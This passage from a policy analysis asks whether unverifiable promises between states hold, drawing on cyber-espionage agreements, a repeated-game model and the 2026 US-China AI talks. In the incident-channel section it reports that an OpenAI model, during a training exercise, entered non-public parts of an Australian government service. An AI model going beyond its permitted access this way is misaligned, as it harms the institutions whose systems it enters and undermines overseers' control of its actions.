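| APT33 | Iran | Several company reports | No clear effect |
| APT34 | Iran | Leak of tools and members' identities | Paused for 8 to 10 weeks |
| APT38 | North Korea | US indictment, 2018 | No clear effect |
| Cobalt | None (criminal gang) | Several company reports | No clear effect |

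The 2017 report on APT10 probably worked as well as it did because its publishers warned the victims beforehand, which let them expel the hackers at the same time. APT29, by contrast, replaced its tools so often that exposing the old ones made little difference.

The two disappearances are hard to interpret, though they look like the strongest evidence for indictments. An exposed group learns which tools and habits gave it away, and if it changes all of them, it looks the same from outside as a group that has disbanded. The students thought that China had probably moved APT1's staff and targets to other units. APT1 also disappeared while Chinese hacking was declining overall and Xi was reorganizing the army. The study covers too few groups, all chosen because they were notorious, to separate these causes.

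Other evidence is mixed. TechTarget reports that CrowdStrike saw no sign in 2019 that the state hackers named in indictments were becoming less active. A year later, according to Columbia SIPA, CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said that indictments had significantly disrupted APT1, APT3 and APT10. Both claims could be true if an indictment breaks up one group but its government gives the work to another.

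The evidence on sanctions comes mostly from the people who use them. In September 2025 RUSI brought together current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the European Union with outside researchers. Participants said that Russia sometimes praises its sanctioned officers at home, and that North Korea still steals cryptocurrency but has more trouble turning it into cash. They also said that sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had little direct effect, but that the threat of broader economic measures had some influence on the 2015 negotiations. Officials have an interest in believing their policies work, so their admission that sanctions on individuals did little is more persuasive than their claims of success.

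Friedman (2026), in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, a largely favorable account, argues that sanctions and prosecutions make hacking more burdensome but don't necessarily stop it. For *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, Hurel and Mott (2025) conducted a rapid review of the evidence and consulted experts. They found it unclear whether deterrence had reduced attacks on critical infrastructure.

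Governments are nevertheless naming hackers more often. France publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks for the first time in April 2025, and Czechia blamed China for an espionage campaign a month later. They may have other reasons for doing this. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) lists six purposes that criminal charges can serve, including disrupting hackers' networks and compensating victims. Another is establishing norms, and *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues from accusations made between 2000 and 2023 that repeated condemnation can gradually do this. Governments would have to condemn the same conduct consistently for that to work. *Strategic Publicity?*, which collected the US government's public accusations against other states from 2010 to 2020, found that they came through four channels with no unified process. A rival would have trouble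 learning from these accusations which operations the United States considered unacceptable.

### China's demand for proof and its own accusations

Weeks before Mandiant published its report, China's Defense Ministry said that accusing the Chinese military without "conclusive evidence" was "unprofessional and groundless". A 2015 report by UN experts, which China and the United States both accepted, partly supports this position. The experts wrote that an attack's apparent origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to hold that country responsible, and that accusations against states "should be substantiated". They did not specify how much evidence is enough or who should see it. The United States and Britain maintain that international law does not require them to publish any evidence.

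China has since made detailed accusations of its own. In September 2022, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 accused the US National Security Agency of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. Their evidence resembled Mandiant's. The hackers kept American office hours, used American keyboard settings, and had tools matching some that had leaked from the agency. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because other hackers could use the tools after the leak.

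In 2024 the same center claimed that US agencies had invented the threat from Volt Typhoon. In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for three alleged employees of the National Security Agency, whom they accused of attacks during the Asian Winter Games. That October China's Ministry of State Security accused the agency of hacking the center that keeps the country's official time.

The United States has not confirmed any of these operations. Edward Snowden's disclosures make American spying on Chinese institutions plausible in general, but they do not prove these cases. The accusations did not concern theft to benefit American companies, so the operations would not have broken the 2015 promise even if they took place. The accusations still let China answer American charges with charges of its own, and a neutral government without its own investigators may find it hard to judge between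 them. The European think tank interface recommends that governments support their accusations with evidence, now that Russia and China make them too.

### Why there is no independent investigator

In 2017 Microsoft proposed an international organization that would investigate state cyberattacks and publish its evidence, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear programs. In a study for Microsoft the same year, the RAND Corporation recommended a consortium of technical experts from companies and universities, with no government members. Such a body could help small countries that cannot investigate attacks themselves, and its findings would be harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

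Governments have not created a joint body to identify who is behind cyberattacks, partly because they would have to give it their evidence. Even allies hesitate to share evidence with each other. All 27 members of the European Union have to approve each of its cyber sanctions, and participants in the RUSI meeting said that members are often unwilling to share the intelligence behind a proposal. By the time of that meeting, the EU had sanctioned only 17 people and four organizations for cyberattacks. A body without governments would avoid this problem, but it would have to rely on much the same technical traces as security companies do, and might depend on those companies for money and data.

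Governments also want to choose when to accuse. Porter observes that they may overlook industrial espionage by a friendly country but prosecute a rival for the same conduct. An independent body could embarrass an ally or force a confrontation at a bad moment. States that expect to be accused have an even stronger reason to object, and they can block a UN body that needs consensus.

The body would also need access to the suspects. Nuclear inspectors visit sites that a government has agreed to open, but no government has offered to let outsiders question its hackers or read their orders. Even a strong finding might not settle a dispute. In 2017 international investigators blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack, and Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the finding and vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

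Governments have turned to joint accusations, as they did over the Microsoft Exchange hack. A group is harder to punish than a single country, but its accusation is not necessarily better supported, because the members may all be relying on the same intelligence.

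## What lets a promise hold without verification?

A government can have good reason to keep a promise even when nobody can verify its compliance. If it cheats, the other side may find out and walk away, and the government would lose the arrangement's benefits. Whether that risk deters cheating depends on what the government would gain by cheating, how likely cheating is to end the arrangement, and how long the arrangement would otherwise last. Economists study such situations as repeated games, in which players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what happened before.

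### A simple model

Suppose two rival governments have promised not to steal trade secrets from each other's companies. Every year each of them decides whether to comply. For one of these governments, assuming that its rival is keeping the promise, the decision depends on five quantities:

- c is the benefit it gets from each year in which the deal is in force, such as fewer thefts from its own companies and calmer trade relations.
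- g is what it would gain, on top of c, by cheating for a year.
- δ is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now.
- p is the probability that the deal ends after a year in which the government cheated.
- q is the probability that the deal ends after a year in which it complied, because the rival wrongly concluded that it had cheated. This is a false alarm.

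A deal that has ended never resumes, and a dead deal is worth 0.

The probability p is lower than the chance of detection because the rival has to discover the theft, trace it to the government, and then be willing to end the deal over it. If each of these steps has an 80% chance, p is only about 0.5.

Let V be the value of the deal to a government that always complies. It receives c this year. With probability 1 − q the deal survives, and next year the government is back in the same position, with V still ahead of it. Therefore

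V = c + δ(1 − q)V, which gives V = c / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

If the government cheats this year and complies afterward, it receives c + g now, but the deal survives only with probability 1 − p. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

c + δ(1 − q)V ≥ c + g + δ(1 − p)V.

This simplifies to

g ≤ δ(p − q)V.

The right-hand side is the largest gain from cheating at which a government would still comply. It equals the value of the deal times the extra risk of losing it that cheating adds, discounted because the loss begins only next year. If a cheater and an honest government are equally likely to lose the deal, p − q is zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat every year.

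### Four examples

With c set to 1, the other figures are in years of the deal's benefit. A temptation of 2 means a year of cheating would be worth as much as two years of the deal.

| Situation | p | q | δ | V | Largest temptation withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 6.90 | 2.79 |
| Frequent false alarms | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.49 |
| Cheating rarely ends the deal | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 6.90 | 0.31 |
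| Government cares little about the future | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.43 |

Deterrence can work without near-certain detection. In the baseline case, a cheater has a 50% chance of escaping detection each year, yet complying is still the better choice unless cheating is worth almost three years of the agreement's benefits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. With payoffs chosen for illustration, a 32% chance of exposing a secret program in time is enough to make cheating unattractive.

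Frequent false alarms lower the figure in two ways. They narrow the difference between how a cheater and an honest government fare, which by itself would cut the figure from 2.79 to 1.24. They also mean that an honest government can expect the deal to last about three years instead of twenty, so it has less to lose. Together, the two effects reduce the figure to 0.49.

When cheating rarely ends the deal, an honest government values the deal as highly as in the baseline. But cheating adds only five percentage points to the yearly risk of losing the deal, compared with 45 in the baseline, so the largest temptation a government can face and still comply is a ninth as large.

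The last row describes a government that gives next year half as much weight as this year. Its leader may expect to lose office soon, or may be planning a war that would end the deal anyway. Detection is as good as in the baseline, but the threat of losing the deal later does little to deter cheating.

Many models of cooperation leave out false alarms, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies repeated games to AI governance, does so explicitly. If the false-alarm rate q were zero in the baseline case, compliance would withstand a temptation of 4.5. A rate of 5% lowers that limit by more than a third.

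False alarms occur in cyberspace. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a series of intrusions into US military networks in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The Defense Department at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had commissioned the attempt as a security test.

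A government can avoid such mistakes by demanding more proof before it acts, but it will also let more real violations pass. Suppose a strict standard of proof lowers q to 0.01 and p to 0.2. Compliance then holds up to a temptation of 1.57. A loose standard that raises q to 0.2 and p to 0.7 gives 1.61. Both are well below the baseline figure, so the best standard lies in between. Baliga and colleagues likewise find that demanding too much certainty can weaken a defender's deterrence.

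Nobody has measured p or q for any of the cyber promises. The examples show the direction of each quantity's effect and how the two interact, but we can't use them to determine whether a particular government would have cheated.

### What the model leaves out

The only punishment in the model is the loss of the deal, but a real victim might also impose sanctions. If sanctions reduce the accused government's payoff by F, the condition becomes g ≤ δ(p − q)(V + F), and V falls to (c − δqF) / (1 − δ(1 − q)), because a false alarm would bring sanctions on a compliant government too. With F at 5, the government in the baseline case complies for temptations up to 4.19 instead of 2.79. But if q is 0.3, V falls to −0.95. The deal is then worse than no deal, so even a government that intended to comply would refuse to sign.

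The model also treats p as fixed, although ending a deal is a choice. A victim may overlook a theft if a confrontation would leave it worse off. In Gan's model, the threat to respond works only if the injured country would be better off responding than waiting, and a cheater can work that out too.

Other countries can interfere with a promise between two rivals. Baliga and colleagues show that when one hacking power becomes more aggressive, victims suspect it more and everyone else less, which encourages the others to attack. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. A government that had promised to stop hacking could similarly disguise its attacks as a third country's, or be wrongly blamed for attacks by a third country.

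An agreement can also become harder to sustain over time. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would catch up with the leader. It would need 12 months at the start but less than six after two years. This leaves the injured country less time to respond, and in the paper's main example the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, even though neither government's preferences have changed. The timing depends on assumed payoffs, but the same mechanism could weaken any promise about a fast-advancing technology.

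Finally, in the model, each side has one decision-maker and a deal either holds or has collapsed. The 2015 agreement fits this poorly, because Chinese contractors may have acted without orders and the agreement eroded while both governments kept it formally in place.

### Cooperation without a world government

Political scientists studied this problem long before states made promises about hacking. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. They explain cooperation largely by states' shared interests, the number of players, and the "shadow of the future", meaning how much expected later dealings influence a present choice.

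In the model, a high c and a low g represent shared interests, and δ represents the shadow of the future. The model has no symbol for the number of players, but that number matters a great deal to the UN norms, which apply to every UN member. A victim is less sure whom to blame when many countries could have launched the attack, and each bystander can leave the punishment to others when many could punish it.

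Axelrod and Keohane also stress perceptions, which they call "always significant and often decisive". A rival's conduct affects a government's choices only through what the government believes about it. They add that repaying cooperation and cheating in kind works well or badly depending on how issues are linked. The American tariffs of 2018 linked issues badly, because they punished China for much besides hacking.

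### Why good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s a group of scholars observed that states obey most of their treaties even though these contain few penalties. They concluded that punishment matters little, and that states usually break rules because the wording is unclear or they lack the means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion.

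They compared it to a school board member who attends orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few wrong notes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose what to commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to violate.

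Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even the threat of a permanent trade war could not support a cut of more than about 37%.

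The 2015 agreement between the United States and China was fairly shallow, meaning that it required little that the two states would not have done anyway. Roughly nine-tenths of the fall in detected Chinese intrusions came before the announcement, and extending that earlier trend is one way to estimate what China would have done without an agreement. The United States, by its own account, promised only to continue what it was already doing. The low number of detected violations in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that a promise can restrain a government that badly wants to cheat. A shallow promise can still be useful if it prevents a return to earlier behavior, but that is a smaller achievement than restraining such a government.

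The argument has limits, which Downs and colleagues partly concede. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that its earlier behavior is a poor baseline. They also accept that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. But governments know how to prepare a penalty, not how to produce such changes on purpose.

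### Why monitoring can reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse to let rivals monitor them for cheating. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, and then the only possible deals are those that each side can check with its own spies and satellites.

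Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programs by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected his life, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspections revealed in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators dropped their demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections after realizing they could not accept them at home either. They settled for access to a single production site and a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without showing how the permitted ones worked.

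Cyber operations are close to the worst case for such a compromise. To confirm that an intelligence service had not stolen a company's designs, an inspector would need to see the service's targets and tools. The inspector's government could then fix the weaknesses those tools exploit, including the ones used for permitted spying. Coe and Vaynman also expect cyber weapons to be harder than warships to limit without inspections, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

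Their main example of a promise that held without inspectors is the 1920s treaty in which Britain, the United States, Japan and other powers limited their largest ships. The parties relied on spies and newspapers to notice a battleship under construction. Downs and colleagues view the same treaty much less favorably, because Japan cheated systematically, one of its cruisers was 20% larger than announced, and the United States missed most of the violations. Both accounts can be right, since an oversized cruiser mattered less than an extra battleship would have. Theft of information leaves less room for small, harmless violations, because someone who copies a design once has all of it.

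Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the damage that false alarms do to a deal, and that gap matters here. In the model, a country can miss a violation but never mistakenly concludes that one occurred.

In the later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some have inspectors and others have barely any monitoring. She argues that states choose light monitoring when they used to trust each other and have become less sure. States that expect cheating normally sign nothing, and when a political change makes them hopeful enough to try, they insist on strong monitoring. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China fits neither pattern, because the two were suspicious of each other and agreed to no monitoring. They may have accepted this because the promise required little of them, or because the United States was relying on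 its threat of sanctions.

### Features that should help

The model and these theories suggest seven features that should help a promise last when nobody can inspect.

One thing that helps a promise hold without verification is a narrow, recognizable prohibition, which both sides would apply to the same facts in the same way. It causes fewer false alarms and gives a cheater fewer excuses. Rules on oil tankers show how much the choice of prohibition can matter. For more than twenty years, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and tankers discharged many times the limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Port officials could see whether a ship had them and could detain it if it didn't, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, according to research that Downs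 and colleagues cite. Compliance with a rule about software rarely has such an obvious physical sign. States also don't want to give up a technology's civilian uses in order to limit its military ones, as Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

When a party gives up little by complying, g stays small. This is the most reliable feature but also the least impressive, because a party that gives up nothing to keep a promise may not be changing its behavior.

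A promise is more likely to hold without verification if the victim can detect a breach quickly. A typical espionage intrusion goes unnoticed for about four months, and cheaters have less to fear if they expect to benefit long before anyone complains. It also helps if the victim can see the forbidden act itself. This is a problem for agreements that forbid only certain uses of stolen files, because the victim can't see what the thief did with them.

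If a penalty is ready in advance, a cheater loses more when the deal ends. The threat of a response is also more believable, because the government has already done the legal and political work. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters more attacks if it can commit beforehand to a plan of retaliation. But after an attack that is especially hard to attribute, the best plan may call for a milder response than the defender would otherwise have chosen.

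A promise also depends on how well each government controls the people who could break it. A contractor who steals without permission makes an honest government look like a cheater, which raises the risk of a false accusation. A dishonest government can blame contractors for operations it ordered, which makes its cheating harder to identify.

When both sides value their wider relationship, they have more to lose than the promise itself. This raises c, and also raises δ if they expect the relationship to last. But a victim who values the relationship may keep quiet about violations.

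The last feature is a channel for complaints. If the accused government can explain an incident, or arrest the person responsible, a mistaken accusation need not end the deal. The channel is useful only if the answers are believable, and an intelligence service that could prove its innocence only by opening its files will usually say nothing.

### How the cyber promises compare

The scores below are judgments based on each promise's history. The UN column covers only the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. The other-countries column covers China's promises to Britain, Australia and Canada on commercial hacking.

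| Feature | US-China, 2015 | UN norm, 2015 | US-Russia hotline, 2013 | Russia-China pact, 2015 | China to other countries, 2015–17 | US-Russia ransomware talks, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, recognizable rule | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Low cost of compliance | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Breach visible to victim | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
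| Penalty ready in advance | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Government control over actors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Valued wider relationship | At first | No | No | Yes | At first | Briefly |
| Channel for complaints | Partly | Since 2024 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Result | Partly kept, then eroded | Reaffirmed, but broken in Ukraine | Used in 2016 | Hacking reportedly rose | Probably broken | Arrests, then collapse |

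The 2015 agreement was narrow, but its rule scores as only partly recognizable because whether a theft violated it depended on the thief's purpose. The UN norm scores "yes" on visibility because blackouts are obvious, and on control because Britain and the United States traced the attacks on Ukraine's grid to Russian military officers. The Russia-China pact scores "no" on cost, assuming that it covers spying. If it does not, China gave up little and the reported rise in hacking did not violate the pact.

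The hotline and the ransomware talks have the most favorable scores, and both produced cooperation that outsiders could see. But both required very little of Russia, which had to answer messages in one case and arrest some criminals in the other. Downs and colleagues would predict cooperation when so little is required, so these cases don't show that the same features would protect a promise that required a government to give up something it valued.

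A more revealing comparison is between China's promise to the United States and its promises to Britain, Australia and Canada. China made all four within two years in nearly the same words, and the clearest difference is that only the United States had sanctions ready. If hacking fell in the United States but not in the other three countries, that would be good evidence that the threat of a penalty matters. But there are no separate counts of hacking for those three countries, and the hacking group APT10 attacked American companies as well as foreign ones.

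The Russia-China pact shows the drawback of a valued relationship. In terms of the model, the relationship gave China more to lose if the pact ended, but it also made Russia, which depended on Chinese trade, less likely to complain or end the pact.

### How much six cases can prove

Six cases can show very little about which features let a promise hold without verification. Even if every score were a plain yes or no, seven features could combine in 128 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Many different theories would therefore fit the table equally well. For example, the recognizable request, how little Russia had to give up, the visible result, or Russia's hopes for the security talks could each explain the ransomware arrests, and we can't tell from the table which one does.

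The cases are not independent either. China and Russia each made promises in four of the six columns, and the evidence that China broke two of its promises involves the same hacking group. Anyone who scores the features already knows which promises failed, which makes it tempting to find a weakness in each of them. The results are also uncertain, because a hidden violation looks the same as compliance. The table includes only promises that governments chose to make, so it provides no evidence about the harder ones they avoided.

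A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. The Russia-China pact was legally binding and the two governments were close, but if the reports of increased hacking are right and the pact covers it, these advantages are not enough to prevent hacking. The hotline remained in use after relations had collapsed, even though no penalty was attached, so a promise that is easy to keep can hold without good relations or a penalty.

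Researchers could score the 225 agreements in Vaynman's collection on the same seven features, which would give them enough cases for statistical comparison. But most of those agreements limit troops or weapons, which a rival can often count from outside, so a pattern found among them might not hold for promises about copying information.

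## What have the United States and China promised about AI?

The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks about AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Neither government has promised the other that it will stop the copying of AI models, control who uses them, or test them before release.

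### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. But later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each declared that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

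This is the clearest promise the two countries have made about AI, and probably the easiest to keep. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government favored this restraint for its own reasons, so neither made its compliance depend on the other's. The governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

The statement also leaves out much, including how heavily a human decision can depend on AI. For example, a general might have ten minutes to decide what to do after an AI system warns of incoming missiles and recommends a response. The general would still make the decision, but almost all the information behind it would come from the AI system.

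### The agreement to talk

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. That April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for efforts to restart the talks.

Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May. Afterward, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not describe its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no statement similar to China's.

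The two sides also disagreed about whose rules they would discuss. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports Bessent's view that there would be no talks if China were ahead in AI. He wanted to start from "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, cites Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

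Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they seem to have taken four months to start. On 20 September he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade consultations in New York, where the two teams also "held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

### The Washington summit

After Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the governments published separate lists of results: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both lists include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

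*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts, which differ in two details. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Americans also called the subject "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese called it AI.

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably harmless, but it could matter in a dispute. Many people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so a government wanting to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary chatbot could say it was not an SI incident.

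China's government called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But a promise to exchange views requires the two governments to do little more than meet.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither seems to have reported a separate meeting for it since. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the United States may count it as the exchange. If the governments do not count it and held no other exchange, they missed the agreement's only deadline about two months after setting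 it.

### The incident channel

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. The governments have not said publicly which incidents qualify or what the receiving government should do after an alert. They also have not said who will staff the channel or whether it will be staffed at all hours, as the US-Russia hotline was.

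The missing threshold is a serious weakness. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government service instead, American officials might have decided that the intrusion did too little damage to report. Chinese officials who found an American company's model in a government network could reasonably have suspected espionage.

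A warning would be especially useful when an incident looks much worse than it is. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Bessent's description also assumes that each incident involves a model that clearly belongs to one side. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, China might not know about the attack, and could say that it had nothing to report because it had no control over that copy.

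### The Shenzhen understanding

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved.

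These are different rules. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first but probably comply with the third, because the operation was already under way. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who approves a new list of targets every few seconds is involved, but has no time to check any of them.

The Chinese account does not mention military action. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's position and does not describe a joint commitment. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two governments published almost identical wording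 for their 2015 cyber agreement, but the AI rule is known only from one side's description in a television interview.

### Extraction, access and testing

The table compares what officials on each side have said about the main subjects.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese officials | Shared promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of models | Accused Chinese companies of it | Left it out of the list of results | None |
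| Access to models | Wanted to keep models from non-state actors | Gave no details in May | None |
| Testing before release | Expected to exchange methods | Left it out of the list of results | None |
| Serious incidents | Announced a channel | Announced a channel | Yes, but without public terms |
| Military use | Described a rule for major operations | Spoke of human control in general | Only for nuclear weapons |

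The United States had complained publicly about extraction well before the September summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The United States repeated the accusations in July and issued a public warning about distillation in September. American officials may have raised extraction in private, but neither list of results mentions it.

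The United States and China came closest to an agreement on access to AI models in May, when Bessent spoke of keeping models from non-state actors, but the September texts did not include that aim. A deal that lets each country's institutions use the other's models is even less likely. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and industry analyst Paul Triolo calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

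Bessent said on 10 November that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be useful, but the two governments could compare testing methods without promising to test anything or disclose what they find. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

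### How 2026 resembles 2015

Xi came to Washington in late September of both 2015 and 2026, after months of American accusations of theft. In 2015 he promised to stop what the Americans were complaining about, but in 2026 he made no such promise in public.

One possible reason is that the threat of punishment was weaker. In 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over hacking. In 2026 the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but American technology companies objected and it had not acted by September, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but it had not publicly offered to relax them in return for a promise about extraction.

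The wider relationship was at stake in both 2015 and 2026. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists Afghanistan first among the results. The 2026 summit also covered tariffs, rare earths, Iran, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and a planned memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the presidents had agreed in May to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both countries therefore have a lot to lose from a quarrel. But they have less reason to count on good relations lasting, because in September they extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future may depend on a meeting in Miami in mid-December.

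The terms were also vague in both years. The 2015 promise depended on whether a thief intended to help a company or a government. Before the 2026 summit, China's state broadcaster CCTV proposed a similar test for the AI talks, saying they should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". As the United States had in 2015, China was proposing a distinction that suited it, since American limits on chip exports would presumably count as competition. The test would be hard to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because the same ability can help a company sell security products or an army break into networks.

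The 2026 agreement is even less detailed than the 2015 agreement, which set a schedule for ministerial meetings and committed each side to answer requests for help. The 2015 agreement also prohibited certain conduct, whereas the 2026 texts mainly provide for communication. A government would find it difficult to violate them except by refusing to communicate or missing meetings.

### Where the comparison may fail

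Breaking an AI promise could bring a much larger gain than stealing trade secrets, because a lead in AI might strengthen a country's whole economy and its armed forces, while a stolen engine design helps one industry. Bessent rejected a slowdown on similar grounds in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If both governments think this way, promises to limit AI development are less likely to hold than the experience of 2015 suggests.

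The record of cyber-espionage agreements may be too discouraging a guide to promises about AI accidents. China gained nothing directly when it stopped stealing from American companies, but both countries would suffer if an AI system escaped human control. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to cooperate, because nationwide chaos caused by AI could threaten its rule. This is plausible, though a government may still hide an accident that would embarrass it.

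AI also changes much faster than the diplomacy does. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. All this happened only a few weeks after the Beijing summit and months before the first known talks, if those began in September. Hacking was changing in 2015 too, but both governments already knew what a stolen trade secret was, whereas a definition of a dangerous model could become outdated between two meetings.

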